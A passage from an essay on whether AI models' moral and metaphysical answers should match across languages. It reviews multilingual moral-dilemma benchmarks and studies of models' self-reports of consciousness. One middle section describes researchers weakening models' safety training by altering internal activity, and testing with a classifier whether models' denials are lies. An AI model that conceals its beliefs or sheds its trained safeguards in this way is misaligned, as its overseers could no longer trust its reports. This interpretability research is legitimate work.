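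Some philosophers reply that the two planets don't disagree. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, which argues against them, these critics attribute our sense that the planets disagree to overlooked details of the story or to limits on what readers can know. *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (2015) defends that intuition against another attempt to explain it away. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a second standard strategy, finding an account of moral language that allows for the disagreement. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, for instance, propose that people who mean different things by a word can be arguing about how to use it, and that this is a serious argument when the word is as important as "right". Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, argues that the thought experiment fails to refute the theory it was aimed at.

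These replies matter for the question of what moral facts are, but they matter less here. Even if the critics are correct and the two planets do not contradict each other, a visitor and a local on the same footbridge still have to decide whether to push the man beside them. If a model answers "yes, push him" to one of them and "no, don't" to the other, nobody can follow both pieces of advice, whatever the words refer to.

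A model is also a single system that uses two languages, so it resembles one bilingual person more than two planets. *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, by Sinhababu, and *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* both apply the thought experiment to a single person. Imagine a woman who learned one word for "ought" from utilitarian neighbours and another from a family that cared mainly about duty. In the footbridge case, she thinks in one language that she ought to push the man and in the other that she ought not to. If she learned that both thoughts were true, she would hardly be satisfied and would feel that she had not yet made up her mind.

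### Quine's doubt about translation

W. V. Quine denied an assumption we have made so far, that two sentences either have the same content or don't. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits the scene equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she must first decide which expression means "the same", and a different decision would make the odd translation fit the speaker's answer too. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

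"Bu daode" presents a milder form of the problem than the rabbit parts, which seem far-fetched. If it is translated as "immoral", many Beijing students hold the startling opinion that killing isn't immoral. If it means something like "shamefully uncivilized", their opinions are ordinary. Quine advised translators to avoid making people deny what is obvious, which favours the second translation. But this principle, known as charity, can hide real disagreements. Chalmers imagines two well-informed communities, one of which says that only humans are conscious while the other says that flies are too. Charity suggests that they mean different things by "conscious". But if both are talking about having experiences, they may mean the same thing, in which case one of them is wrong.

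Critics such as Noam Chomsky replied to Quine that the evidence in every science fits several theories, and that translation is no different. Even if Quine was right, a tester can still ban a word and see what disagreement remains, because banning a word requires no definitions. Chalmers argues that verbal disputes would exist even if no sentence were true purely because of what its words mean. Quine's argument is a reason to compare many related sentences before deciding that two words match, since a single pair of answers fits too many translations.

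### Questions about consciousness and questions about conduct

When a word's meaning differs between languages, conflicting answers to "Is this conscious?" are easier to excuse than conflicting answers to "May I do this?" The first question is about classification, and several classifications can be correct at once. For example, a bee can have "yishi" in one sense of the Chinese word and lack it in another. But when the model answers the second question, it is helping a person make a decision, and that person must either do the act or not.

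This is only a difference of degree. If a question is clearly about experience, such as whether an injured bee feels anything at all, then answering yes in one language conflicts with answering no in any other. Conversely, a question about what someone "may" do can concern law, etiquette or morality. A model could say in one language that a guest may leave before the host has eaten, meaning that nothing terrible would follow, and in another that he may not, meaning that it would be rude. If we then ask in both languages whether the guest should go home now to look after a sick child, a sensible model gives the same answer.

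Questions about what something is also lead to questions about how to treat it. Suppose a model tells a cook in one language that lobsters are conscious, and tells a second cook in another language that lobsters lack the reflective self-awareness implied by that language's nearest word for "conscious". Both statements could be true. But if both cooks then ask whether it is all right to boil a lobster alive, the difference between the words no longer justifies different answers.

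### Two norms for a multilingual model

A developer has to decide whether a model's answers may differ between languages, even when they don't contradict each other. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two norms a developer could adopt. Cross-language consistency requires a model to give the same answer to a question in every language. Folk consistency requires its answer in each language to fit how ordinary speakers of that language use the relevant word.

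One of their cases shows that the norms can be incompatible. Someone who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. Does this person know how to ski? In a study by Mizumoto, 19 percent of English speakers said yes, compared with 68 percent of Japanese speakers who read the story in Japanese. A model that has to answer yes or no has four options:

| Answer in English | Answer in Japanese | Cross-language consistency | Folk consistency |
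|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Violated | Satisfied |
| No | No | Satisfied | Violated in Japanese |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Violated in English |
| Yes | No | Violated | Violated in both |

No row satisfies both norms. Better translation would not help, because Mizumoto and colleagues consider the Japanese sentence a correct translation of the English one. An earlier linguistic analysis, which they cite, found that the Japanese construction concerns how one ought to do a thing, while the English one concerns what a person is able to do. If so, Chalmers's test dissolves the conflict. Speakers of both languages can agree that the learner could describe a good turn and would probably fall over when attempting one. A model that answered no in English and yes in Japanese would break the norm of cross-language consistency without contradicting itself. (The same researchers put this story and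 others to chatbots, with mixed results.)

### Arguments for giving everyone the same answer

Equal treatment is the most obvious reason to want matching answers. Suppose two couples on the same street are considering the ultimatum from the earlier example, in which wealthy parents demanded a paternity test. One couple asks a chatbot about it in English and the other in Chinese. The chatbot tells the first couple that they are treating the girlfriend badly and the second that they are being reasonable, though nothing about the two families justifies the difference. The answers also matter to the girlfriends, who didn't choose the language of the question.

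The couples are unlikely to find out that their answers conflict, since few people ask a chatbot the same question in two languages. Those who do can choose the verdict that suits them. Someone who knows that an adviser is strict and a friend is lenient can allow for it, but a chatbot has the same name and manner in both languages, so its users may not expect its advice to differ.

Predictability is a related concern. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) argue in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* that what companies present as one global model behaves more like a collection of systems, one for each language, that fail in different ways. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks such as translation and programming with prompts in about 200 languages. The models were free to decline, but on most tasks they attempted well over 90 percent of the requests and got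 far fewer right. Their answers about which languages they handled were also unreliable. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183 languages depending on the wording of the question. These failures concern competence rather than values, but they show how little warning users get. If a developer has checked a model's moral advice only in English, a user who writes in Amharic has no way of knowing that.

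### Arguments for following local usage

If a chatbot follows most English speakers and tells a Japanese speaker that the learner doesn't know how to ski, it is using Japanese badly. The listener will take the sentence in its Japanese sense and form a false belief about what the learner has studied. Dictionaries and language teachers follow local usage to avoid such misunderstandings.

Answers that match across languages may also all be the English answer. Mizumoto and colleagues suspect that if models develop a single internal concept of knowing how, it will mostly reflect the English text that dominates their training. Mukherjee and colleagues observe that models frequently apply the norms of English-speaking societies when they write in other languages. A developer who wants agreement between languages, and has the most data and staff in English, will be tempted to treat the English answer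 as correct and train the others towards it, which would apply one group's standards equally to everyone.

The people affected may not notice, because those who work in English tend to take its concepts for granted. Mizumoto and colleagues quote a complaint by Cliff Goddard and Wierzbicka about biologists who postulate a "universal sense of right and wrong". Goddard and Wierzbicka argue that "right" and "wrong" are English words without precise equivalents in many languages, so the biologists' idea may be more parochial than they think.

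Folk consistency does not require a model to share the moral opinions of a language's speakers. If most speakers of a language believe that daughters should inherit less than sons, that is an opinion about inheritance. Their word for "fair" may still work exactly like the English one, and a model can use it to disagree with them. But usage and opinion are hard to separate in practice, as the research on "bu daode" showed. Speakers of the same language also do not always agree. About a third of the Japanese speakers did not say that the learner knew how to ski, and people in Hong Kong and Beijing apply "bu daode" differently.

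The case for matching answers across languages is stronger for some questions than for others. Answers about "knows how" and "yishi" should be allowed to differ out of respect for usage, since a uniform answer would misinform people. Usage is much weaker grounds for telling two couples to treat their sons' girlfriends differently because they asked in different languages. Words such as "cruel" and "rude" are harder to classify because they both describe an act and condemn it. If a model calls a joke rude in Korean and harmless in English, it may be correctly reporting a difference in manners, or it may be holding Korean speakers to a stricter standard.

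### Answering under each reading

A model does not always have to choose between the norms, because it can explain how the words differ instead of answering yes or no. It could tell both English and Japanese speakers that the learner knows the technique but cannot yet ski. It could tell a Chinese speaker that bees perceive things, that they lack the language-based awareness psychologists call "yishi", and that scientists disagree about whether they feel anything. It could say that Ewa and Marek kept their agreement and that Ewa earned more than she got. These answers use Chalmers's device of splitting a word in two, and they keep the same content across languages while following each language's usage.

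The approach only works if the model notices the mismatch, which is difficult when a word seems to have an exact translation. Most questions don't need it, and users would be annoyed if a chatbot distinguished three senses of "know" whenever they asked for directions. It also doesn't help someone who has to answer yes or no on a form.

This approach also fails in the footbridge case. "Pushing him is right in one sense and wrong in another" doesn't help the person standing there decide what to do, and if the disagreement is bedrock, it isn't true in the way the answer about skiing is. A model could use such phrases to make a real moral disagreement look like one about vocabulary. When a model's answer about what someone should do is uncertain, it would be more honest to state that uncertainty in every language.

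### What developers ask of their models

Some of what developers publish about how they want their models to behave bears on the choice between the norms. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) requires its models to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". Neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override this rule. In OpenAI's example, identical proofs of Pythagoras's theorem by Mike and Maria must get the same grade. The example is about names, but the reasoning seems to cover two couples who describe the same quarrel in different languages.

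Under another rule in the Model Spec, aimed at flattery, the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not change with the question's phrasing. A translation is arguably a kind of rephrasing, so the rule favours matching answers about facts in different languages. It doesn't settle the skiing case, where the dispute is over whether the two sentences state the same fact.

On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants its models by default to present laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a side. A model that did this would reverse its verdicts between languages less often, because it would give fewer verdicts. Its answers could still lean in different directions, for example if it mentioned parental authority mainly in Chinese and the girlfriend's dignity mainly in English. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental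 violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which its models should clearly say are wrong. Nothing in the rule suggests that this depends on the language.

OpenAI also limits localization, the practice of adapting a product to a particular country or language. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localization may override only the lowest level of rules in the Model Spec, except where the law requires more. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* repeats this commitment. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes mainly on other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers and questions with false premises. These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and it acknowledged in the 2025 version that the models in use did not yet fully follow them.

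In a new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to adapt its tone to the setting but keep its underlying values constant, which favours consistency in moral advice. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome.

The constitution says that Anthropic uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean. This is sensible within one language, but "immoral" in English and "bu daode" in Chinese normally mean different things. If Claude followed English usage when writing in Chinese, it would call killing "bu daode" and puzzle some readers. If it followed the Beijing students' usage, it would apply the word more readily to spitting in the street than to killing, and would need another word to condemn murder.

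## Experiments on knowledge, consciousness and other metaphysical questions

In the experiment closest to our question, Mizumoto and colleagues gave commercial chatbots stories like the one about the learner who has studied skiing but never skied. They asked the chatbots, in English and Japanese, whether the person in the story knows how to do something. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what this kind of knowledge is. Some think that knowing how to ski consists of knowing facts, such as where to put one's weight in a turn, while others think it is a separate kind of state, closer to a skill. Both sides have usually assumed that "know how" and its translations refer to the same state in every language.

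### How people answer

A second story reverses the first, with an ability that nobody learned. Ken, a schoolboy, sings so badly that his friends giggle. His father hires a surgeon to operate on him in his sleep and make him a good singer, and nobody tells Ken. The next time he goes to karaoke he sings perfectly, and he decides that he must be a good singer. Does he know how to sing well? About a hundred speakers of each language answered each question. Mizumoto and colleagues report these shares of people who said yes:

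| | English speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The learner knows how to ski | 19% | 68% |
| Ken knows how to sing well | 79% | 17% |

Japanese speakers can't just be readier to say yes, since they mostly said no about Ken. The researchers add that a cultural explanation would need two large differences working in opposite directions, and nobody has found either. But a single attitude, that knowledge has to come from study, would explain both rows of the table.

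Evidence about grammar is more convincing. *Knowing How in Japanese* (Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto, 2019) gives the linguistic analysis mentioned earlier, in which the Japanese sentences are about how one ought to do something rather than the ability to do it. Japanese speakers use a word for "can" when they mean the ability. In a later survey, the same group asked people which sentences sounded unnatural. In one sentence, the speaker claims to know how to swim from reading a book but admits to being unable to swim. About 63 percent of English speakers found it unnatural, compared with at most 16 percent of Japanese speakers for the Japanese versions. When the sentence was about knowing how to spell "silhouette" but being unable to spell it, around 80 percent found it unnatural in both languages. The languages differ when a person can know the method and still be unable to do the thing, as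 with swimming. Someone who knows the order of the letters can normally spell the word, so both meanings of "know how" give the same result for spelling.

### How chatbots answer

Mizumoto and colleagues ran their trials between June and September 2024. They chose finished commercial products because these reflect what developers want their models to do. They thought that finding a shared concept inside a model would not settle the matter, since a word's meaning depends on how speakers ought to use it. A model with a single internal concept of "knowing how" might still answer differently in Japanese because it follows Japanese usage.

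The chatbots gave different answers in the two languages, but they also disagreed with one another, and individual chatbots gave inconsistent answers. The researchers describe the result as a conceptual barrier to transferring knowledge between languages. Much work on multilingual models aims to make whatever a model learns in one language available in all the others. For "know how", such transfer would produce errors, because a true English sentence can become false when correctly translated into Japanese.

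If a chatbot contradicts itself within Japanese, its disagreement with its own English answers may be more of the same instability. One way to check is to compare its answers using two common Japanese verbs for "know", "shitte-iru" and "wakatte-iru". In an earlier survey with a slightly longer skiing story, 58 percent of Japanese speakers said yes with the first verb and 57 percent with the second, compared with 18 percent of English speakers, so people's answers varied far more with the language than with the verb. If a chatbot's answers vary as much between the two verbs as between the two languages, it has no stable Japanese view to compare with its English one.

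The skiing story alone is also not enough to show that a chatbot follows local usage. A chatbot that generally tended to say yes in Japanese would match Japanese speakers on skiing but contradict them on Ken. To show that it follows local usage, its answers to both stories would have to reverse between languages, in opposite directions. The philosophers had also published versions of these stories in English-language papers before the trials, so a model might have learned their results along with the language. Chatbots from the summer of 2024 are now several generations old. The experiment shows that such differences can occur, but it is poor evidence of how often they occur in current models.

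*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) found that models differed less between Chinese and English than human speakers do. It tested words like "this" and "that", whose reference depends on whose point of view the listener adopts. When the task combined another person's viewpoint with a word for something near, 86 percent of Chinese speakers chose the same option, compared with 62.5 percent of English speakers. Models showed no such difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates in four conditions never differed by more than 6 percentage points between the two languages, and the overall pattern was closer to English usage. This may be because the models reason in an English way even when they answer in Chinese. But they did badly in both languages whenever they had to take another person's viewpoint, so they may just be weak at the task.

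Both studies concern folk consistency, which the models did not reliably achieve in either one. Neither study shows a change in a model's views about what exists.

### What models say about consciousness in English

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the same models answer the same questions about consciousness in several languages, so we have no direct evidence on whether their answers change with the language. The related studies used questions in English, but they show how firmly models deny being conscious and how they come to deny it. From this we can work out what a multilingual test might find.

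Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, questioned eight models from three families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. The main set of 51 questions included "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" Each question also had versions about language models in general and about humans, and each version had a negated form. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the answer "Yes".

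The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gave an average probability of 0.97 when the questions were about humans and 0.12 when they were about itself. The largest Llama model gave 0.96 and 0.22. Denials were even firmer for questions about emotions, such as whether the model can feel enjoyment, with three models from different families giving probabilities of 0.03 or less.

A model might deny being conscious while treating the denial as false. To test for this, Kaiser and Enderby trained a simple statistical classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treated "yes" as the true answer to a question. They used questions with known answers and instructed the model to answer some of them falsely. The classifier indicated that models treated their denials of consciousness as true. It gave the opposite result when models denied knowing things they almost certainly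 knew, such as how certain frauds work. The denials of consciousness are therefore probably not lies, but the models' training could have changed both what they say and what they treat as true. Kaiser and Enderby note that a model can be truthful and still lack accurate knowledge of itself.

Models could not always understand the questions, and this would be a bigger problem in a multilingual test. The smallest Qwen model assigned a probability of about 0.59 to being conscious, which is close to chance but could be read as a mild belief. A small Llama model assigned only about 0.30 to *humans* being conscious. A large model with a weak command of some language could produce similar figures in that language, and a tester might mistake its poor comprehension for a different view of consciousness.

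In their written reasoning, the models often took "you" to mean the human user. On questions about senses such as hearing and touch, for example, one version of GPT-OSS, a family of models from OpenAI, gave 0.56 for itself but 0.04 for language models in general. Japanese usually leaves out the word for "you", so a careless translation could make this confusion worse.

### How firm the denials are

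Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models usually reported experience after being prompted to attend to their own activity for a while. Developers train most leading models to disclaim consciousness when asked about it directly, so the researchers instead asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Each of the seven models reported an experience in 66 to 100 percent of its 50 trials. Six of the seven never did when asked the same question without first attending to their own activity.

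Claude 4 Opus was the exception. It reported an experience in every trial without preparation, in 82 percent of trials after writing about the Roman Empire, and in only 22 percent after writing about consciousness as a topic. Berg and colleagues suggest that the prompts triggered a trained disclaimer only when they mentioned consciousness. This result comes from one model, and the other six denied experience even when the final question avoided the word "consciousness". But if a denial can depend on one English word, a translation that uses an unfamiliar word might not trigger it.

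When Kaiser and Enderby tried similar preparation, Qwen's average probability that it was conscious rose to 0.31. Most of the increase came from a few questions, such as whether it could attend to its own mental states. Its probability that humans are conscious fell from about 0.97 to 0.68, so the preparation seems to have made its answers less certain about both itself and humans.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the stock denial of consciousness to the example dialogues used in fine-tuning. The denial was common in those dialogues but almost absent from the pretraining text. The study used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers had released intermediate versions and training texts. The dialogues contained roughly 0.6 billion word-sized pieces of text, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Training on them made the models speak of themselves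 as an AI by default, and later training on people's preferences suppressed the remaining claims to be conscious.

The learned denial also depended on the format of the conversation. Chat programs insert hidden markers that show whose turn it is. Removing them eliminated most of the trained self-description and changed the answers more than any rewording of the question did. The largest of these models had only 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may answer more consistently. Šekrst cites a survey by DeTure that found consistent denial across 115 models from more than 25 providers.

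Šekrst concludes that a model's trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence about its inner states than a trained claim to be conscious. By the same reasoning, if a model denied being conscious in English but claimed to be conscious in French, we would learn something about its training but not whether it has experiences.

### Beliefs about animals, God and life after death

Training a model to deny its own consciousness may also affect what it says about other metaphysical questions. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of three small models to weaken the effects of safety training. The models then attributed more mind to themselves, animals, natural objects and machines, and expressed more belief in God. But their ability to work out what people in a story think or know did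 not change significantly.

In a fuller version of the study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), they added a second alteration that pushed the models towards asserting that they are conscious. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10 for questions about how much of a mind something has, with answers from 500 US residents where the researchers collected them:

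| Mind attributed to | Model as released | Safety training weakened | Pushed to claim consciousness | US residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | |
| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Technology | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | |

The study's title describes a return to human beliefs, which occurred on some questions. As released, the models leaned strongly against life after death, at −0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. Americans averaged +0.61, and the altered models, which claimed consciousness, reached +0.53. But the altered models also attributed far more mind to machines and oceans than Americans do, whereas the unaltered models had nearly matched Americans. A general tendency to give higher ratings would explain part of this increase, but not why the ratings for humans barely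 changed, though these had less room to rise.

The direction of the effect on belief in God is more certain than its size. The earlier version of the study put the increase from weakening safety training at 2.94 points. In the later version, the average rose only from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6. All three models are small and fairly old, and the questions were in English, with Americans as the only comparison. Many people live in places where attributing a spirit to a river is more common than in the United States, and the researchers did not test whether the models would answer differently in those people's languages.

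### What to expect in other languages

Denials of consciousness come mainly from fine-tuning. These results suggest that if a developer's example dialogues are mostly in English, the denials may carry over only partly to other languages, so a model would deny being conscious less often in Japanese, for example. It might also deny having "ishiki", the usual Japanese word for consciousness, but be less sure whether it has a "kokoro", a heart or mind, because "ishiki" is closer to the word used in the English denials.

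There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen in large models. They share many concepts between languages, and a denial attached to a shared concept would carry over to other languages. Kaiser and Enderby also found denials across dozens of differently worded English questions, including questions about enjoyment that never mention consciousness, so the habit is probably more general than a response to one word.

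Comparing developers would make the prediction easier to test. Alibaba has obvious reasons to fine-tune Qwen in Chinese as well as English, while Meta has less reason to do so with Llama. If fine-tuning data is the cause, Llama's denials should weaken more than Qwen's when the questions are in Chinese. If both weaken equally, the Chinese words or the Chinese pretraining text would be a better explanation.

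Results from Kim and colleagues suggest another way to tell the causes apart. When they made models claim consciousness, ratings for animals and for natural things such as the ocean rose too. If denial training is weaker in some language, all of these ratings should be higher in that language. But if writers in that language only speak more often of the sea as having a spirit, the ratings for the ocean should be higher while the model's claims about itself stay the same.

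### The missing experiment

A test in English, Chinese, French and Japanese should vary the word as well as the language. These are reasonable starting points:

| | Usual word | Self-awareness | Feeling or experiencing | Broader word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | conscious | self-aware | feel | mind |
| Chinese | yishi | ziwo yishi | ganshou | xinling |
| French | conscient, conscience | conscience de soi | ressentir | esprit |
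| Japanese | ishiki | jikaku | kanjiru | kokoro |

The entries in a column are near-equivalents, and native speakers would have to put them into natural questions. French needs both the adjective and the noun in the first column, because only the noun can also mean moral conscience. In the second column, the Chinese and French expressions for self-awareness contain the usual word for consciousness, but the Japanese "jikaku" does not contain "ishiki". If the word itself triggers denials, a question about self-awareness should trigger them more reliably in Chinese or French than in Japanese.

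Researchers should ask each question about the model itself, language models in general, an adult human, a bee and a stone. The answers about the human and the stone show whether the model understands the question. If a model is unsure in French whether an awake, healthy adult is "conscient", it has a problem with French, and its answer about itself tells us little. The question about the model should use the model's name instead of "you", which the model could take to mean the user.

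Negated questions would catch a model that agrees with everything, but they are hard to translate. In Japanese, answering "yes" to "Aren't you conscious?" normally means "That's right, I'm not", whereas an English speaker would naturally say "no" to mean this. Kaiser and Enderby largely avoid the problem by beginning every question with "Is it true that", so that "yes" confirms the statement in either language. The chat format must also stay the same in all languages, because it greatly affected the models that Šekrst studied.

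With four languages, four expressions, five subjects, both plain and negated forms, five rewordings and twenty repetitions, each model would give 16,000 answers, a small job by current standards. The rewordings would show how often a model's answer flips between two wordings in the same language, which gives a paraphrase baseline. A difference between English and Japanese means little unless it exceeds that baseline.

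Suppose a model denies having "ishiki" in 98 percent of its answers but says in 60 percent that it has a "kokoro". This could be conceptual variation, and the column about feeling would help to decide whether it is. If the model firmly denies in both English and Japanese that it feels anything, it has one view of itself and is using "kokoro" in a broad sense. If it says in English that it feels nothing but in Japanese that it feels something, and the difference persists across rewordings, its stances conflict.

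### The soul, the afterlife and free will

Other metaphysical questions need the same care with wording. Cross-country surveys often ask about religion, but their usual wording can hide what a person believes. The English question "Is there life after death?" covers both heaven and rebirth. The Chinese word "laishi" means a next life and suggests rebirth, so a model that expected people to go to heaven might answer yes in English and no in Chinese without changing its view. Kim and colleagues asked models in English whether they had a soul. The average rating was 2.35 out of 10 for the released models and 7.43 for those pushed to claim consciousness. A Japanese version could use "reikon", which suggests something that can leave the body at death, or "tamashii", which can also mean the spirit a craftsman puts into his work. With "tamashii", the rating could be high for reasons unrelated to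 the afterlife.

Questions about free will raise a different problem, because English uses the same phrase for two ideas that French separates. An English speaker who says she signed a contract "of her own free will" means only that nobody forced her. A French speaker would say "de son plein gré" for that and keep "libre arbitre" for the philosophical question of whether anyone's choices are really up to them. A model asked whether people have free will might therefore answer yes in English, on the grounds that people often act without being forced, and no in French, on the grounds that every choice has a prior cause. To find out whether its views differ, a tester could describe a woman whose choice had causes from before she was born, and ask in both languages whether she deserves blame for it.

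## Experiments with moral dilemmas translated into several languages

Researchers have run far more multilingual experiments on moral dilemmas than on consciousness. They usually translate a set of short stories that each end in a choice, and give every version to the same models. Most of the studies then compare a model's answers in each language with human answers, instead of simply counting how often its verdict changes between languages. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can disagree with people for reasons unrelated to its values.

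### The first studies

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models reason differently about ethics depending on the language of the prompt. For *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 a multilingual version of the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test from the 1970s in which people resolve a dilemma and then rank the considerations that mattered to them. All three models tended towards the same resolution in every language on two dilemmas, one of which asks whether a garage owner should hire a good mechanic whose ethnicity some customers dislike. On another dilemma, about a student protest, all three models gave resolutions that varied with the language. The researchers suspected that in some languages the models were either answering at random or working out an answer as if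 in English and translating it back.

Other early work borrowed from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, put 6,500 of these scenarios to twelve models in ten languages. Five models gave almost no usable answers and three more chose more or less at random. In the remaining four, preferences changed with the language, but not in the way human preferences do. No model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern groups that the human data suggested.

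Some languages also produced far less usable data. Across all the models, 38 percent of the Arabic sessions contained a refusal or an unreadable answer, compared with 1 percent of the English ones.

Llama 3 70B gave the strangest results. It tended to save fewer people rather than more, pets rather than humans, people of low rather than high status, and passengers rather than pedestrians. People taking part in the Moral Machine tended the other way on all four. In the prompt, the model was a self-driving car that had to type "1" or "2" to choose between two outcomes, each describing who would be run over. If the model instead typed the number of the group to be *saved*, its preferences would appear reversed. Vida and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another study of the same model makes it plausible.

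In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to complete a sentence about which group the car "should save". With this wording, Llama 3 70B was one of the three models closest to human preferences. The instructions therefore seem to have affected Llama's apparent morality much more than the language did.

Their dataset, MultiTP, has 460 English stories, which Google Translate put into 107 languages. For each model they measured six preferences, such as how often it saved the young over the old, and treated the six numbers as a point in space. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's point and the human one:

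misalignment = √[(difference on preference 1)² + … + (difference on preference 6)²]

A model that differs from people by 20 percentage points on every preference scores 0.2 × √6, or about 0.49. The maximum is 2.45.

All 19 models' preferences changed with the language, and the most sensitive model varied less than twice as much as the least sensitive. In most models, misalignment had no significant correlation with the number of people who speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had a misalignment of 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that models serve speakers of smaller languages worse.

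That conclusion goes too far. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a model has learned from, since Hindi has many more speakers than German but far less text on the web. A model can also score well without a good command of the language, because people's preferences in the Moral Machine are mostly moderate and guessing comes fairly close to them. In the study by Vida and colleagues, the three models that chose at random were closer to human preferences than GPT-3.5 was.

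Llama 3.1 70B always saved humans over animals in most languages, but gave animals more weight in a group that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. Speakers of these languages have no obvious shared attitude to animals that would explain this. The difference may instead reflect weaker comprehension, because a model that follows a text less well will give less extreme answers.

Stories with one clearly acceptable answer are a better test of comprehension. In *Histoires Morales* (2025), which presents such stories in French, a Mistral model had to choose between a moral and an immoral action. In 10 percent of cases it chose the moral action in English but the immoral one in French. Few people would defend the immoral actions, so the model probably understood the French less well, rather than having looser moral standards in French. Stating the relevant moral rule in the prompt increased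 its moral choices by 2.15 percent in English but by only 0.69 percent in French. A Llama model in the same study sometimes refused to answer, but only 1 percent of the refusals recurred when the researchers repeated the test with a different random seed, so a refusal in one language and an answer in another would usually be due to chance.

### Thirteen newer models in six languages

In the revised version of their study, Farid and colleagues tested 13 models that anyone can download, including recent ones from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and the dilemmas came from four collections:

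| Collection | Original language | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | English | 148 stories about breaking a rule, perhaps for a good reason |
| ETHICS | English | Separate tests on everyday morality, duties, justice, well-being and character |
| CMoralEval | Chinese | 6,072 pairs of a situation and an action |
| UniMoral | All six | 194 choices between two actions in each language |

Farid and colleagues used a translation model to translate the first three into the other languages. UniMoral needed no translation, because its creators had collected the dilemmas and the human verdicts separately in each language. On these native dilemmas, the average score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

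These figures are weighted F1 scores, which measure how well a model's verdicts match human ones. Suppose people call an act permissible in 60 of 100 dilemmas. A model calls it permissible in 50, and people agree with it in 40 of those. Its precision for "permissible" is 40/50, or 0.80, and its recall is 40/60, or 0.67. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

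The same calculation for "not permissible" gives 0.67. The weighted F1 is the average of these two results, weighted by how often people gave each answer, and is about 0.70 here. A model that always agreed with people would score 1.

When two answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores 0.33. The average score for Hindi is therefore below chance. Different values could explain this only if the models disagreed with the majority verdict of Hindi speakers more often than they agreed with it, which is hard to believe of models that agree with English speakers most of the time.

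The results for individual models make it harder still. This table shows five of the thirteen:

| | English, native dilemmas | Hindi, native dilemmas | Hindi, everyday morality | Hindi, duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

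The two Llama models did about as well on the native dilemmas in Hindi as in English. Without them, the Hindi average falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 26B did very well on everyday morality in Hindi, so they are clearly competent in the language, but they scored only 0.13 on duties. OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, did better on duties than on everyday morality.

Failures to answer in the required format might explain this pattern, which neither values nor a general weakness in Hindi would produce. The models had to return their reasoning and a numerical verdict in a strict machine-readable format, and Farid and colleagues print an example in which a model gave no readable verdict in Hindi. A model can score 0.13 without any moral disagreement if unreadable answers count as wrong or if it defaults to the same number every time.

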